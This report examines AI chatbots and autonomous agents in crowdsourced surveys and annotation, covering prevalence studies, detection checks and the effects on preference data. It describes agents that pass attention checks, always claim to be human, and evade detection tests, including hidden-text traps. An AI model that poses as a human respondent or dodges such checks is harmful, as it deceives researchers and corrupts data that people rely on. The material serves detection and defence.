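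Two of Yupp's rules would have made farming less attractive. According to Make Tech Easier, each chat cost credits, and better feedback earned more of them. Under the first rule, clicking through comparisons is profitable only if the average reward exceeds the cost of a chat. The second rule is harder to apply because a preference can't be checked against a correct answer. A company can reward detailed reasons instead, but a chatbot can write those in seconds. It is unclear how Yupp judged the quality of feedback or how much farming it faced.

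Yupp shut down in March 2026, less than a year after launching, despite having raised $33 million. Its founders said that the product had not found a strong enough market, partly because AI models had improved so quickly, according to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*. Developers still paid for human judgments, but they bought them from other companies. The Next Web reports that in early 2026 annualized sales passed $1 billion at the labelling company Mercor and nearly reached that level in the AI training business of its competitor Handshake.

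## Workers who answer with a language model

Companies that pay for human judgments need to know that a human made them. An annotator can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer, or have an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, do the whole job. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three cases:

1. A person takes part but asks an LLM for help with some answers, usually the written ones. These are LLM-assisted responses.
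2. A person gives an agent the link to a survey, and the agent fills it in. The agent is then an autonomous respondent.
3. An agent works inside a managed panel, a pool of registered participants, with no human involved. It has to hold an account, take part repeatedly and get past the panel's own checks.

Evidence about one case reveals little about the others. A record of pasted text suggests that a person used a chatbot. An agent has been shown to be able to finish a survey, but that does not show that agents are answering surveys on a panel.

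Most of the evidence comes from paid surveys, but AI researchers hire from the same platforms. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues questioned 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 had done so to evaluate models' outputs and 38 to train models.

### People who ask a chatbot for help

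Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They then trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. It labelled 21 of 46 summaries (46%) as ChatGPT's at a lenient threshold and 15 (33%) at a strict one. With so few summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%. The widely repeated range of 33–46% also describes only one task on one platform, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers had picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

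Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more ordinary task, a survey about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025 they recruited 250 people in the United States and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using an LLM if they copied a passage of at least ten words from the survey and pasted in a passage of at least ten words from elsewhere, if they pasted at least once per written question, or if they admitted using one.

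By these rules, 8% of 50 participants on Prolific had used an LLM, compared with 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. The samples are small, so the margin of error is wide (roughly 2% to 19% for Prolific), but chance cannot explain the gap between the platforms. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Some MTurk workers may have reported using one by clicking at random, but this hardly affects the total because the pasting rules had already flagged 17 of the 19 who reported it. Closely related internet addresses, a possible sign that one operator ran several accounts, appeared among 40.8% of the MTurk participants.

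A larger study supports the Prolific figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) finds that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants, studied from May to July 2025, submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves, although the researchers had tried to deter this.

Higher figures for Prolific usually measure something other than language model use, such as copying and pasting. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted on a page with a written question. Some had clearly used a chatbot, including one who wrote "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Others may have copied a word to look it up. Among Xu and Malkin's participants, 30.7% copied or pasted at least once, and many of them did nothing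 else suspicious.

Self-reports cover a longer period than a single survey. Stanford's business school reports that about two-thirds of some 800 Prolific participants said they had never used an LLM for a written survey answer, and about a quarter said they sometimes did. If a third of participants do this occasionally, a rate of 8 or 9% in any one survey is plausible.

In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience reported seeing LLM use in their data. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. A researcher who found one suspicious answer in a thousand counts as much in these figures as one who found hundreds, and others may have missed LLM use in their data. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

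Of the 44 who noticed LLM use, 57% removed the suspect answers, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% kept some without special treatment. Anyone who later trains a model on a dataset from this last group will take those answers for human writing.

### Asking, and blocking the paste command

Before the task began, Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants to agree not to use AI. None of them met the criteria for suspicion, compared with four of the 50 who had received no request. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because if the request had no effect, all four would still have fallen in the unasked group by chance about 6% of the time. Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24% of workers used LLMs even after being asked not to. Velutharambath and colleagues also warn that a request may give some workers the idea of using an LLM.

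Blocking copy and paste worked badly on MTurk. It made pasting chatbot text harder but gave workers no reason to answer carefully. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of the 51 workers who took the survey with pasting disabled still used an LLM. Some workers had apparently switched off the block, since 13.7% of the responses had no record of typing. Useless answers replaced some of the chatbot text, with 29.4% of participants giving responses such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

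A longer survey did not lead to more LLM use. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected 2% of participants in a ten-minute version of using an LLM, compared with 8% in the five-minute version. Chance could easily produce this difference.

### Recognising a chatbot's text

Text classifiers work best on the task they were built for. Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier was right 99% of the time in tests, but it only had to recognise one chatbot's summaries of 16 abstracts, written from the same instructions that the workers received. General tools did much worse. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised six of ten ChatGPT summaries, and OpenAI's classifier at the time caught 26% of model-written texts. Detection is harder still when a worker asks for a different style or uses another model. Only five of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM use relied on automatic detectors.

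More of them, 28, judged by whether the writing style resembled a chatbot's. Human readers can be useful as long as workers don't try to hide their use of a language model. In Xu and Malkin's study, two readers suspected 17.9% of the participants, and the pasting and self-report rules had also flagged 80% of those participants.

Some questions make LLM use easier to spot. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected LLM users named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants did. The others were more likely to choose a friend, a late relative or a performer. A worker who knows about the question can easily give a personal answer, so it helps identify only careless LLM users.

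Developers need to know whether an answer reports what the worker thinks, and even a perfect classifier for model-written text would not show this. Some workers have an opinion and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar, while others have none and submit whatever it writes. The resulting texts may look the same.

### Keystrokes and pasting

Keystroke logs record how an answer was entered into the form. If a worker submits 200 characters but pressed only 15 keys, the text came from somewhere else. In the study of 928 Prolific participants, researchers flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers, then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text. These records are firmer evidence than an impression of style, and an accused worker can dispute them specifically.

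Pasting does not prove that a chatbot wrote the text, since some people draft their answers in another program. A worker can also avoid pasting by using a chatbot on a phone and retyping its answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that many do, because retyping takes as long as answering honestly, but people may use a chatbot to avoid thinking, not to save time. The suspected users in their study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. A very fast answer is therefore a poor sign of LLM use, even though 28 of the 44 researchers had treated it as one.

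Workers who use LLMs don't always do worse on other checks. In the study of 928 participants, those flagged for LLM use outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Annotators like these would easily pass golden questions. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected users did worse on a simple comprehension question, which 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Nearly all of the suspected users were on MTurk, where some workers may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

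Logs are much better at detecting chatbot use in written feedback than in preference data. An annotator who compares two answers can copy both into a chatbot and click on the one it prefers. The log then shows copying but no pasting, and if the annotator uses a screenshot, it may show neither. Logs can also record switching to another browser tab, but people do that for many reasons. Xu and Malkin found that treating frequent switching as a sign of chatbot use produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users.

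### Agents that can finish a survey

Researchers designed attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", to catch bored people and simple scripts. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that a language model nearly always passes them. Westwood built an autonomous respondent that received an invented age, education, income and home state for each survey and remembered its earlier answers. It took 20 attention checks 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 attempts.

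Westwood's agent also handled questions meant to expose it. Some were reverse shibboleths, which are tasks that a language model can do but most people can't, such as writing code in an old programming language. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks, as many people would. When asked whether it was a human or an LLM, it always said it was human.

This evidence concerns only agents that somebody directs to a survey, and it is incomplete even for them. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for his experiments without the part of the software that moves the mouse and types into the page. The 99.8% therefore measures whether the answers would pass, not whether the whole agent would evade a system that monitors its behavior. He demonstrated the complete process separately on the survey platform Qualtrics.

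Ready-made agents were less likely to complete a survey. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin asked three of them to take their survey, 270 times in all. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed the version asking for human answers seven times. On the ordinary version, agents told to avoid detection were less likely to finish. Those that finished usually identified themselves as AI when the survey asked. A request not to use AI may therefore deter some agents more reliably than it deters people, though Westwood's results show that suitable instructions can stop agents from disclosing that they are AI.

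Surveys that anyone can join through a public link have the least protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey advertised through social media and professional groups in September 2025. The organisers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. No panel had checked who the respondents were, so the case doesn't show whether agents can enter a managed panel.

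### Platform-level checks

A platform can also look at signals outside the answers, such as the browser, the device, the network and the account's history. Prolific launched such a check in February 2026. It looks for signs that software is operating the browser, according to Gordon's *Authenticity checks* (2026). Gordon, who works for Prolific, tested it with five agents, including one that Prolific had built to avoid detection. Each agent took a survey 25 times, and the check caught all 125 attempts. It wrongly flagged none of 124 surveys taken by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

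Gordon and colleagues then used the check in the field, in a study that Prolific funded. According to Retraction Watch, the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The study's abstract, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), reports 13 samples from 10 platforms and a range of 11–16% for MTurk.

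The flagged responses were also inconsistent and showed little comprehension. When the researchers ran LLM agents through the survey, the agents outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged responses came from conventional scripts that click through a survey without processing the questions. This inference is reasonable, although a badly configured LLM agent could also produce poor answers.

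The 16% is compatible with Xu and Malkin's 83.7% for the same platform. Prolific checks for software that takes the survey by itself, while most of Xu and Malkin's suspects appear to have been people pasting answers from a chatbot.

### How much a flag proves

A check that correctly cleared all 124 people tested could still flag up to about 2.4% of real people by mistake, at the usual 95% confidence level. If its false-alarm rate is a, the chance of clearing 124 people in a row is (1 − a)^124, which falls to 5% when a is about 2.4%.

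Whether that matters depends on how common agents are. If p is the share of respondents who are agents and s the share of agents that the check catches, then

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)a)

A check's flags are less reliable when agents are rare. If 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, a check that catches every agent but wrongly flags 2.4% of people will flag those 10 and about 24 of the 990 people, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. If 40% of respondents are agents, about 97% of the same check's flags are correct.

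The table applies this formula to the methods in Gordon's test, on the assumption that 1% of respondents are agents.

| Method | Agents caught | People cleared | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check | 100% | 100% | 30% or more |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 96% | 19% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% | 12% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% | 3% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% | 2% |
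| Consistency between answers | 30% | 85% | 2% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 69% | 2% |

On these figures, nearly everyone who fails an attention check is a person. The illusions caught every agent, but a platform that relied on them would also exclude almost three in ten honest participants.

In Prolific's field study, its check flagged fewer than 1% of responses outside MTurk, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 1%, even if every flag was wrong. The low total is good evidence that agents of the kinds the check can detect were rare, but it doesn't show that the flagged responses came from agents. On MTurk, the check flagged 16% of responses. A false-alarm rate of 2.4% would explain only a small part of that, and about 87% of the flags would be right.

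The "125 of 125" result is weaker evidence about other agents than it appears, because the surveys came from only five agents and repeated runs of one agent are likely to resemble each other. If the check catches each agent either always or never, the test amounts to five successes in five attempts, which is compatible with missing up to 45% of all kinds of agent. The human side of the test was also easy, because Gordon recruited people with the highest approval ratings on Prolific, who may have more ordinary habits and equipment than other workers.

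The same caution applies to Prolific's separate check for LLM-assisted answers. Gordon reports that 98.7% of its flags were right in testing, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. The 98.7% figure depends on what share of the test answers were AI-written. If 1% of answers in a real study were AI-written and the check caught them all, about 63% of its flags would be right at the same false-alarm rate.

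Small error rates also add up for workers who take many surveys. In the Stanford study, 40% of Prolific participants had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. If a check has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and its errors are independent, an honest worker who takes 100 surveys has a 39% chance of being falsely accused at least once. To show that a check's false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, a company would have to test it on about 600 verified people without an error. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 error-free tests.

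### An audit of seven platforms

False alarms about bots have misled researchers before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a dispute over a claim that 97% of the responses in a dataset came from bots. Justin Sulik, a psychologist who helped write a reply, considered 5–10% a more realistic estimate of how much online data is junk. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that unusual response times in one of their Prolific datasets pointed to bots. Chetverikov objected in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that such times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepted that its markers were insufficient but maintained its warning, supporting it with videos of agents completing three typical experiments.

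In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by first giving 12 detection tests to 211 people who took the survey in person, and to a range of AI agents. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the people failed them, and others because almost every agent passed.

Five tests separated the two groups well. The best measured typing, including its speed, rhythm and number of key presses. Others used reverse shibboleths, reCAPTCHA and instructions to give an unlikely answer, written in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

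| Platform | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The right-hand column is not the share of agents, because it includes false alarms. If f is the share that failed and the tests catch every agent, then the share of agents is

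p = (f − a) / (1 − a)

With a = 2.4%, this gives 3.7% for Prolific and 39.5% for MTurk. The Prolific figure is compatible with there being no agents, since Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. Unsupervised people may paste text or look up answers, which would raise the false-alarm rate online and lower these estimates.

Zhang and colleagues' results therefore support Prolific's finding that agents are rare on Prolific and common on MTurk. They give less support to the claim that every platform except MTurk is almost free of agents, since the Qualtrics panel's failure rate was eight times that of the people tested in person. The two studies used different tests and samples, so part of the gap between their results may come from people who pasted chatbot answers. Amazon has since announced that MTurk would stop taking new customers at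 the end of July 2026.

Both field studies examined working panels, but neither shows whether a flagged agent was running its own account. A registered participant may have given it the link for one survey. No published study has demonstrated the third case on Rothschild and colleagues' list, an agent that builds up an account history and keeps taking surveys undetected.

### Westwood and his critics

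Westwood argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. He is concerned that even a few AI agents could change a poll's result. Using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race, with about 1,600 respondents each on average, he calculated that between 10 and 52 agents favouring one candidate could have changed who was ahead. He also sees a financial motive, because his agent could complete a survey for about five cents when a typical survey pays $1.50. He does not claim that agents dominate survey panels, and he doubts that anyone can measure their number exactly.

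Rothschild and colleagues reply that Westwood and others conflate three risks and then claim that the whole field is vulnerable. An agent that passes one survey would still need a credible account, and panels such as Prolific track identities, devices and behaviour across surveys. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, adds that fraud is profitable only at scale, and that limiting each person to one account prevents this. Gordon also objects that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with real people's. Westwood's paper acknowledges that gap and notes that the agent correctly named suspiciously many state capitals.

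These positions conflict less than their tone suggests. A panel in which 1% of respondents are agents may be adequate for most research. But 1% of a 1,600-person poll is 16 respondents, which is within Westwood's range for a close race if they all favor the same candidate. People who run agents to earn survey payments have no reason to coordinate the answers that way, but a political campaign would.

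The critics have a commercial interest. Gordon works for Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise the company, as their reply discloses. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026. Two authors of the field study work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The study's academic authors told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites the study's results in an open letter that also promotes the company's identity and authenticity checks. Westwood has no such product to sell, but he does have an interest in defending his prominent warning.

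Each side also criticises the other for withholding something. Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers but, to prevent misuse, held back the scripts that enter them into Qualtrics. Rothschild and colleagues say that nobody can validate his central claims because he has not released his code. That overstates what he withheld, but an outsider would need the scripts to test the complete agent against a platform's defences. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run the agent against Prolific's checks. Westwood, who declined to work on Prolific's study, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify its results because the company has not made its tool available to them. Prolific's customers can use the tool in their studies, but using it does not show them how it works.

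Zhang and colleagues come closest to a neutral test. They added advice on avoiding detection to Westwood's prompt and gave it to several agents. Their five tests detected every agent that worked without human help. The tests also detected all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. When a person assisted ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, the tests detected it only two-thirds of the time.

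One agent escaped detection every time, but its designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, and the agent did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. At that cost nobody would use it to earn money, but somebody who wanted to change a survey's result might, and the cost may fall. The agent succeeded because its designer knew what to avoid, which also gives Prolific a reason to keep its methods secret. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep varying their tests.

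## When a model's answer is a poor substitute for a person's

A worker who secretly uses a chatbot may do no harm. Developers openly train on judgments from language models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model ranks the answers instead of a person, and Coyne notes that early studies found the results about as good as with human feedback, or better, at a much lower cost. Models can also improve people's labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) finds that people labelling preference data with LLMs matched a reference set of human labels more often than people working alone, especially on uncontroversial questions. A worker who pastes a question into a good model may therefore submit a better label than they could have produced alone.

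A worker who secretly uses a model may have broken a rule, but that doesn't make the label bad. The argument that secret use damages the data depends on four claims: that the developer wanted information the model lacks, that the copied answer leaves this information out, that the developer can't correct for help it doesn't know about, and that workers who consult similar models make the same mistakes. Some of these can be true while others are false. For example, an accurate label can still mislead a developer about how many people support it.

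### What the worker could have added

Some tasks need information that only people can supply. The medical summaries in the previous section came from a task designed to study how information gets lost as people retell it, as Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. A chatbot's summary may be better than a worker's, but it isn't evidence of what people leave out. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) discusses a survey that asked people to describe a specific time they had used an AI tool for programming at work. A chatbot can write a plausible story in response, but the story isn't a record of what happened to the respondent.

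A worker who reads the model's answer critically could put the missing information back. To see how much people correct, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers tag 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. The workers chose from 20 tags, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and five people tagged each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's tags as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. With a second model and a second set of conversations, the study collected about 7,000 annotations. (The Schroeder and colleagues abstract counts 350 annotators, a longer version of the paper 410.)

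The table shows what share of GPT-4's tags the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Workers found the tags about equally helpful whether or not they knew an AI had produced them.

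GPT-4's suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude. The tag for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. When Schroeder and colleagues compared the same GPT-4 tags with each group's tags, the average F1 score was 0.47 for unassisted workers and 0.79 for workers who had seen the suggestions. GPT-4 may have reminded people of tags they had overlooked, and the experiment can't rule this out because the task is subjective.

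These workers were at least supposed to review the suggestions. Someone who secretly uses a chatbot to save effort has less reason to disagree with it, so their answers probably reflect even less of their own judgment.

The developer can't easily correct for this, because a chatbot removes the usual signs of low effort. The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* points out that a bored respondent used to write a few words and now submits a polished paragraph. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that these submissions are rare but that researchers routinely approve them. A developer who knew that 30 of 100 labels came from one model could count them as one source instead of as 30 people.

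### Checking a fact

Suppose a developer asks workers whether a chatbot gave the correct date for a treaty. A good model often has the information needed to answer, and may well have more of it than the workers do. But developers ask several people to catch individual mistakes, and this fails if the workers all get their answers from chatbots that make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so the problem may grow as models improve.

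Some wrong options are tempting, and people might choose them too. Kim and colleagues had no human comparison for these questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough one for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for effective sample size, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

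Consulting many models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Shared errors partly explain the vote's lower score, but weaker models can also outvote the best one. A developer who hired 15 workers and unknowingly received one answer from each of these models would have done better to ask the best model once.

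When workers secretly use a model for fact-checking, it mostly costs the developer money and creates false confidence. It does more damage when the developer wants to find a model's errors. If a chatbot and the model used to check it are both wrong on 15 of 100 questions, and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the check will miss nine errors. A worker who looks up the answers in a reliable source could catch them.

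### Ranking two poems

There is no correct answer to which of two poems is better, so a developer who asks people wants to know what they like and how much they disagree. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and people often disagreed. Reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings less closely when people disagreed or considered the answers about equally good.

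Part of that drop is a statistical effect. When all the answers have similar ratings, there is little variation to predict, and an average is less certain when the raters disagree. The finding is therefore weak evidence that models have poor taste, and even a model with good taste could distort the data.

Suppose 60% of readers prefer poem A to poem B, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score gap of 0.41. If 30 of 100 workers, chosen at random, copy their answers from a model that always picks A, A's share rises to 72% and the gap to 0.94. The model's choice matches the majority's, but a reward model trained on these answers learns a gap more than twice as large as the one readers' own answers would give.

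Written answers can also lose variety. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They concluded that different models converge on similar ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this overstates the uniformity. When they repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used the river image, but the rest used many others, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas reached the similarity score that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence, simply because both answers responded to the same request. Pairs in the original study reached that score two to three times as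 often, so some uniformity remains.

Neither study shows that people's answers would be more varied, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowd workers to test this, but left it out of their results because they suspected that LLMs had written most of it. Answers written by LLMs could not show how much people's answers vary, however good the metaphors were.

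Veselovsky and colleagues found that the workers' summaries their classifier attributed to an LLM kept more of the original's keywords than the others did (40.1% against 31.2%), which suggests higher quality. But they also resembled one another more (45.6% against 27.1% on a similarity measure). The classifier was trained on model-written summaries and may have picked out the most typical ones, which would exaggerate this gap. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that people answering a survey about mental health gave similar answers to similar questions and different answers to different ones. This link was much weaker when an AI agent filled in the survey as an invented person.

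### Judging whether a remark is offensive

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that models can estimate a group's average view surprisingly well, even though a model belongs to no community. They used 120 online comments, for each of which at least 50 members of a group had given their own judgments. Models then estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

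This is possible because one person's yes or no says little about a whole group. Suppose 70% of a community finds a remark offensive. A single member's answer counts as either 100% or 0%, and its average squared error is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

With k members, the expected squared error is 0.21/k. A model that estimates 90% when the true figure is 70% has a squared error of 0.04, about the same as five members. Fifty members would have an error of 0.0042, about a tenth of the model's. The model is good value for a developer who can afford only a few labels, but more copies of its answer would not improve the estimate.

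The result supports openly asking a model for a percentage, but not workers copying a model's verdict when the developer has asked for their own view. If all fifty members paste the remark into a chatbot and submit its answer that the remark is offensive, the developer records 100% instead of 70%. The squared error is 0.09, more than twice that of the model's estimate, and the data no longer show the disagreement within the community.

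Models also did worse on narrower and less common groups. People were significantly better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Turning on reasoning mode sometimes made a model's estimates worse, apparently because the model began to apply a general definition of toxicity instead of predicting the group's reaction.

If the annotators are there to represent the public, a good estimate of their judgments is not enough, because when an annotator copies a model's answer, the model's judgment is counted in place of that person's. Amin and colleagues accept that the people affected should take part in some decisions. They also needed human judgments to measure the models' accuracy. If those people had copied their answers from a chatbot, the models would have looked more accurate than they were.

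### The effect on reward models

Nobody appears to have measured what secretly assisted labels do to a trained reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) comes closest, having randomly reversed labels in a public preference dataset. Reversing 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most developers. The average score gap between better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. As more labels were reversed, the scores also depended more on answer length.

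LLM-assisted labels would probably be even harder to notice, because their errors follow the model's patterns and many of the labels are correct. If the test labels come from the same workers, measured accuracy could rise, as GPT-4's did in the tagging experiment. The developer would then believe the reward model had learned people's preferences when it had learned to predict a chatbot's.

### Discouraging secret use

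In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to get answers written without an LLM. They divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the summarising task. Some workers saw the text as an image or could not copy and paste. The researchers asked some workers to use their own words and explicitly told others not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. The table shows the estimated share of LLM use.

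| Request | No obstacle | Text as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

An explicit request combined with an obstacle cut LLM use by almost half. The vaguer request made little difference overall. However, even among summaries that looked human, those from workers who had received the explicit request kept 6.2% fewer keywords, perhaps because the workers avoided the original's wording. Blocking the paste command also removes one of the developer's best signs of LLM use. The image is probably a much weaker obstacle today, since chatbots can read images.

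*Who Answered This Survey?* suggests making honest answers easier to give by asking people who seem to be using an agent for just two or three words on what matters most to them. With poems, a developer might learn more from a reader's few words about why they preferred one than from a chatbot's polished paragraph, though the essay doesn't test this idea.

### When disclosed assistance is acceptable

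Disclosing that a model produced a label removes much of the problem. A developer who knows this can choose the model, test it for bias and count its answer once. In Constitutional AI, a form of RLAIF, people write the principles and a model applies them, so developers know that the rankings come from a model and not from a survey of the public.

Disclosure doesn't make the labels accurate, though. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that GPT-4's labels were generally good but varied greatly in quality between tasks, and they call for checking them against human labels. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, conclude that LLMs make good assistants but poor independent annotators. The published version of the prevention study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, suggests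 asking whether the data should represent people and whether the differences between those people matter. LLM assistance is most likely to do harm when both answers are yes. A developer can still accept it for checking dates, or for a rough first estimate of a large group's opinion.

In some studies, unassisted answers would be misleading. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when AI use should count as part of how people normally respond. For example, if a developer wants to know which code programmers accept at work, and those programmers normally review code with an AI tool, taking the tool away would make the data less realistic.

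The same article calls for a minimum reporting checklist for online studies. Documentation for a preference dataset would need to cover at least the following.

| What to record | What it allows users to do |
|---|---|
| Whether the labels represent the designers' views, a fact or a group's opinions | Judge whether a model's answer is a fair substitute |
| The model, version, date and prompt behind each assisted label | Count repeated answers from one model as one source |
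| The worker's answer before and after seeing a suggestion | Measure how much the suggestion changed |
| The rules on AI use, the checks for it and the treatment of suspect answers | Estimate how much undisclosed use remains |
| A random sample that people labelled without assistance | Measure the model's errors on this task |

Recording the worker's first answer is especially useful because it preserves their own judgment even if the suggestion then changes their mind. It also takes more work, because the worker has to judge each item without help first. A worker can still consult a chatbot before giving that first answer, so the record's reliability depends on the developer's other checks.

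## Scoring answers when the truth is unknown

A developer who asks people which of two poems they prefer has no known answers to check the responses against, so golden questions won't work. Neither will text detectors, because a preference label is a single click. But the developer usually has several people's answers to each question, and the pattern of agreement among them gives some information about who actually did the task.

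An example can show how different methods use this pattern. Suppose workers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. An LLM answers yes to half of them, and so do careful workers. The careful workers agree with the LLM on 60% of the questions and with each other on 80%. Other workers paste every question into the LLM and submit its answer.

### Estimating the truth and the error rates together

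If a developer knew the true answers, it could easily work out each worker's error rate. If it knew the error rates, it could estimate the true answers by trusting reliable workers more. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both at once:

1. Start with a guess at the true answers, for instance the majority vote on each question.
2. For each worker i, estimate the chance Γᵢ(h, l) that the worker answers l when the truth is h. This is the share of l among the worker's answers to questions whose truth currently appears to be h.
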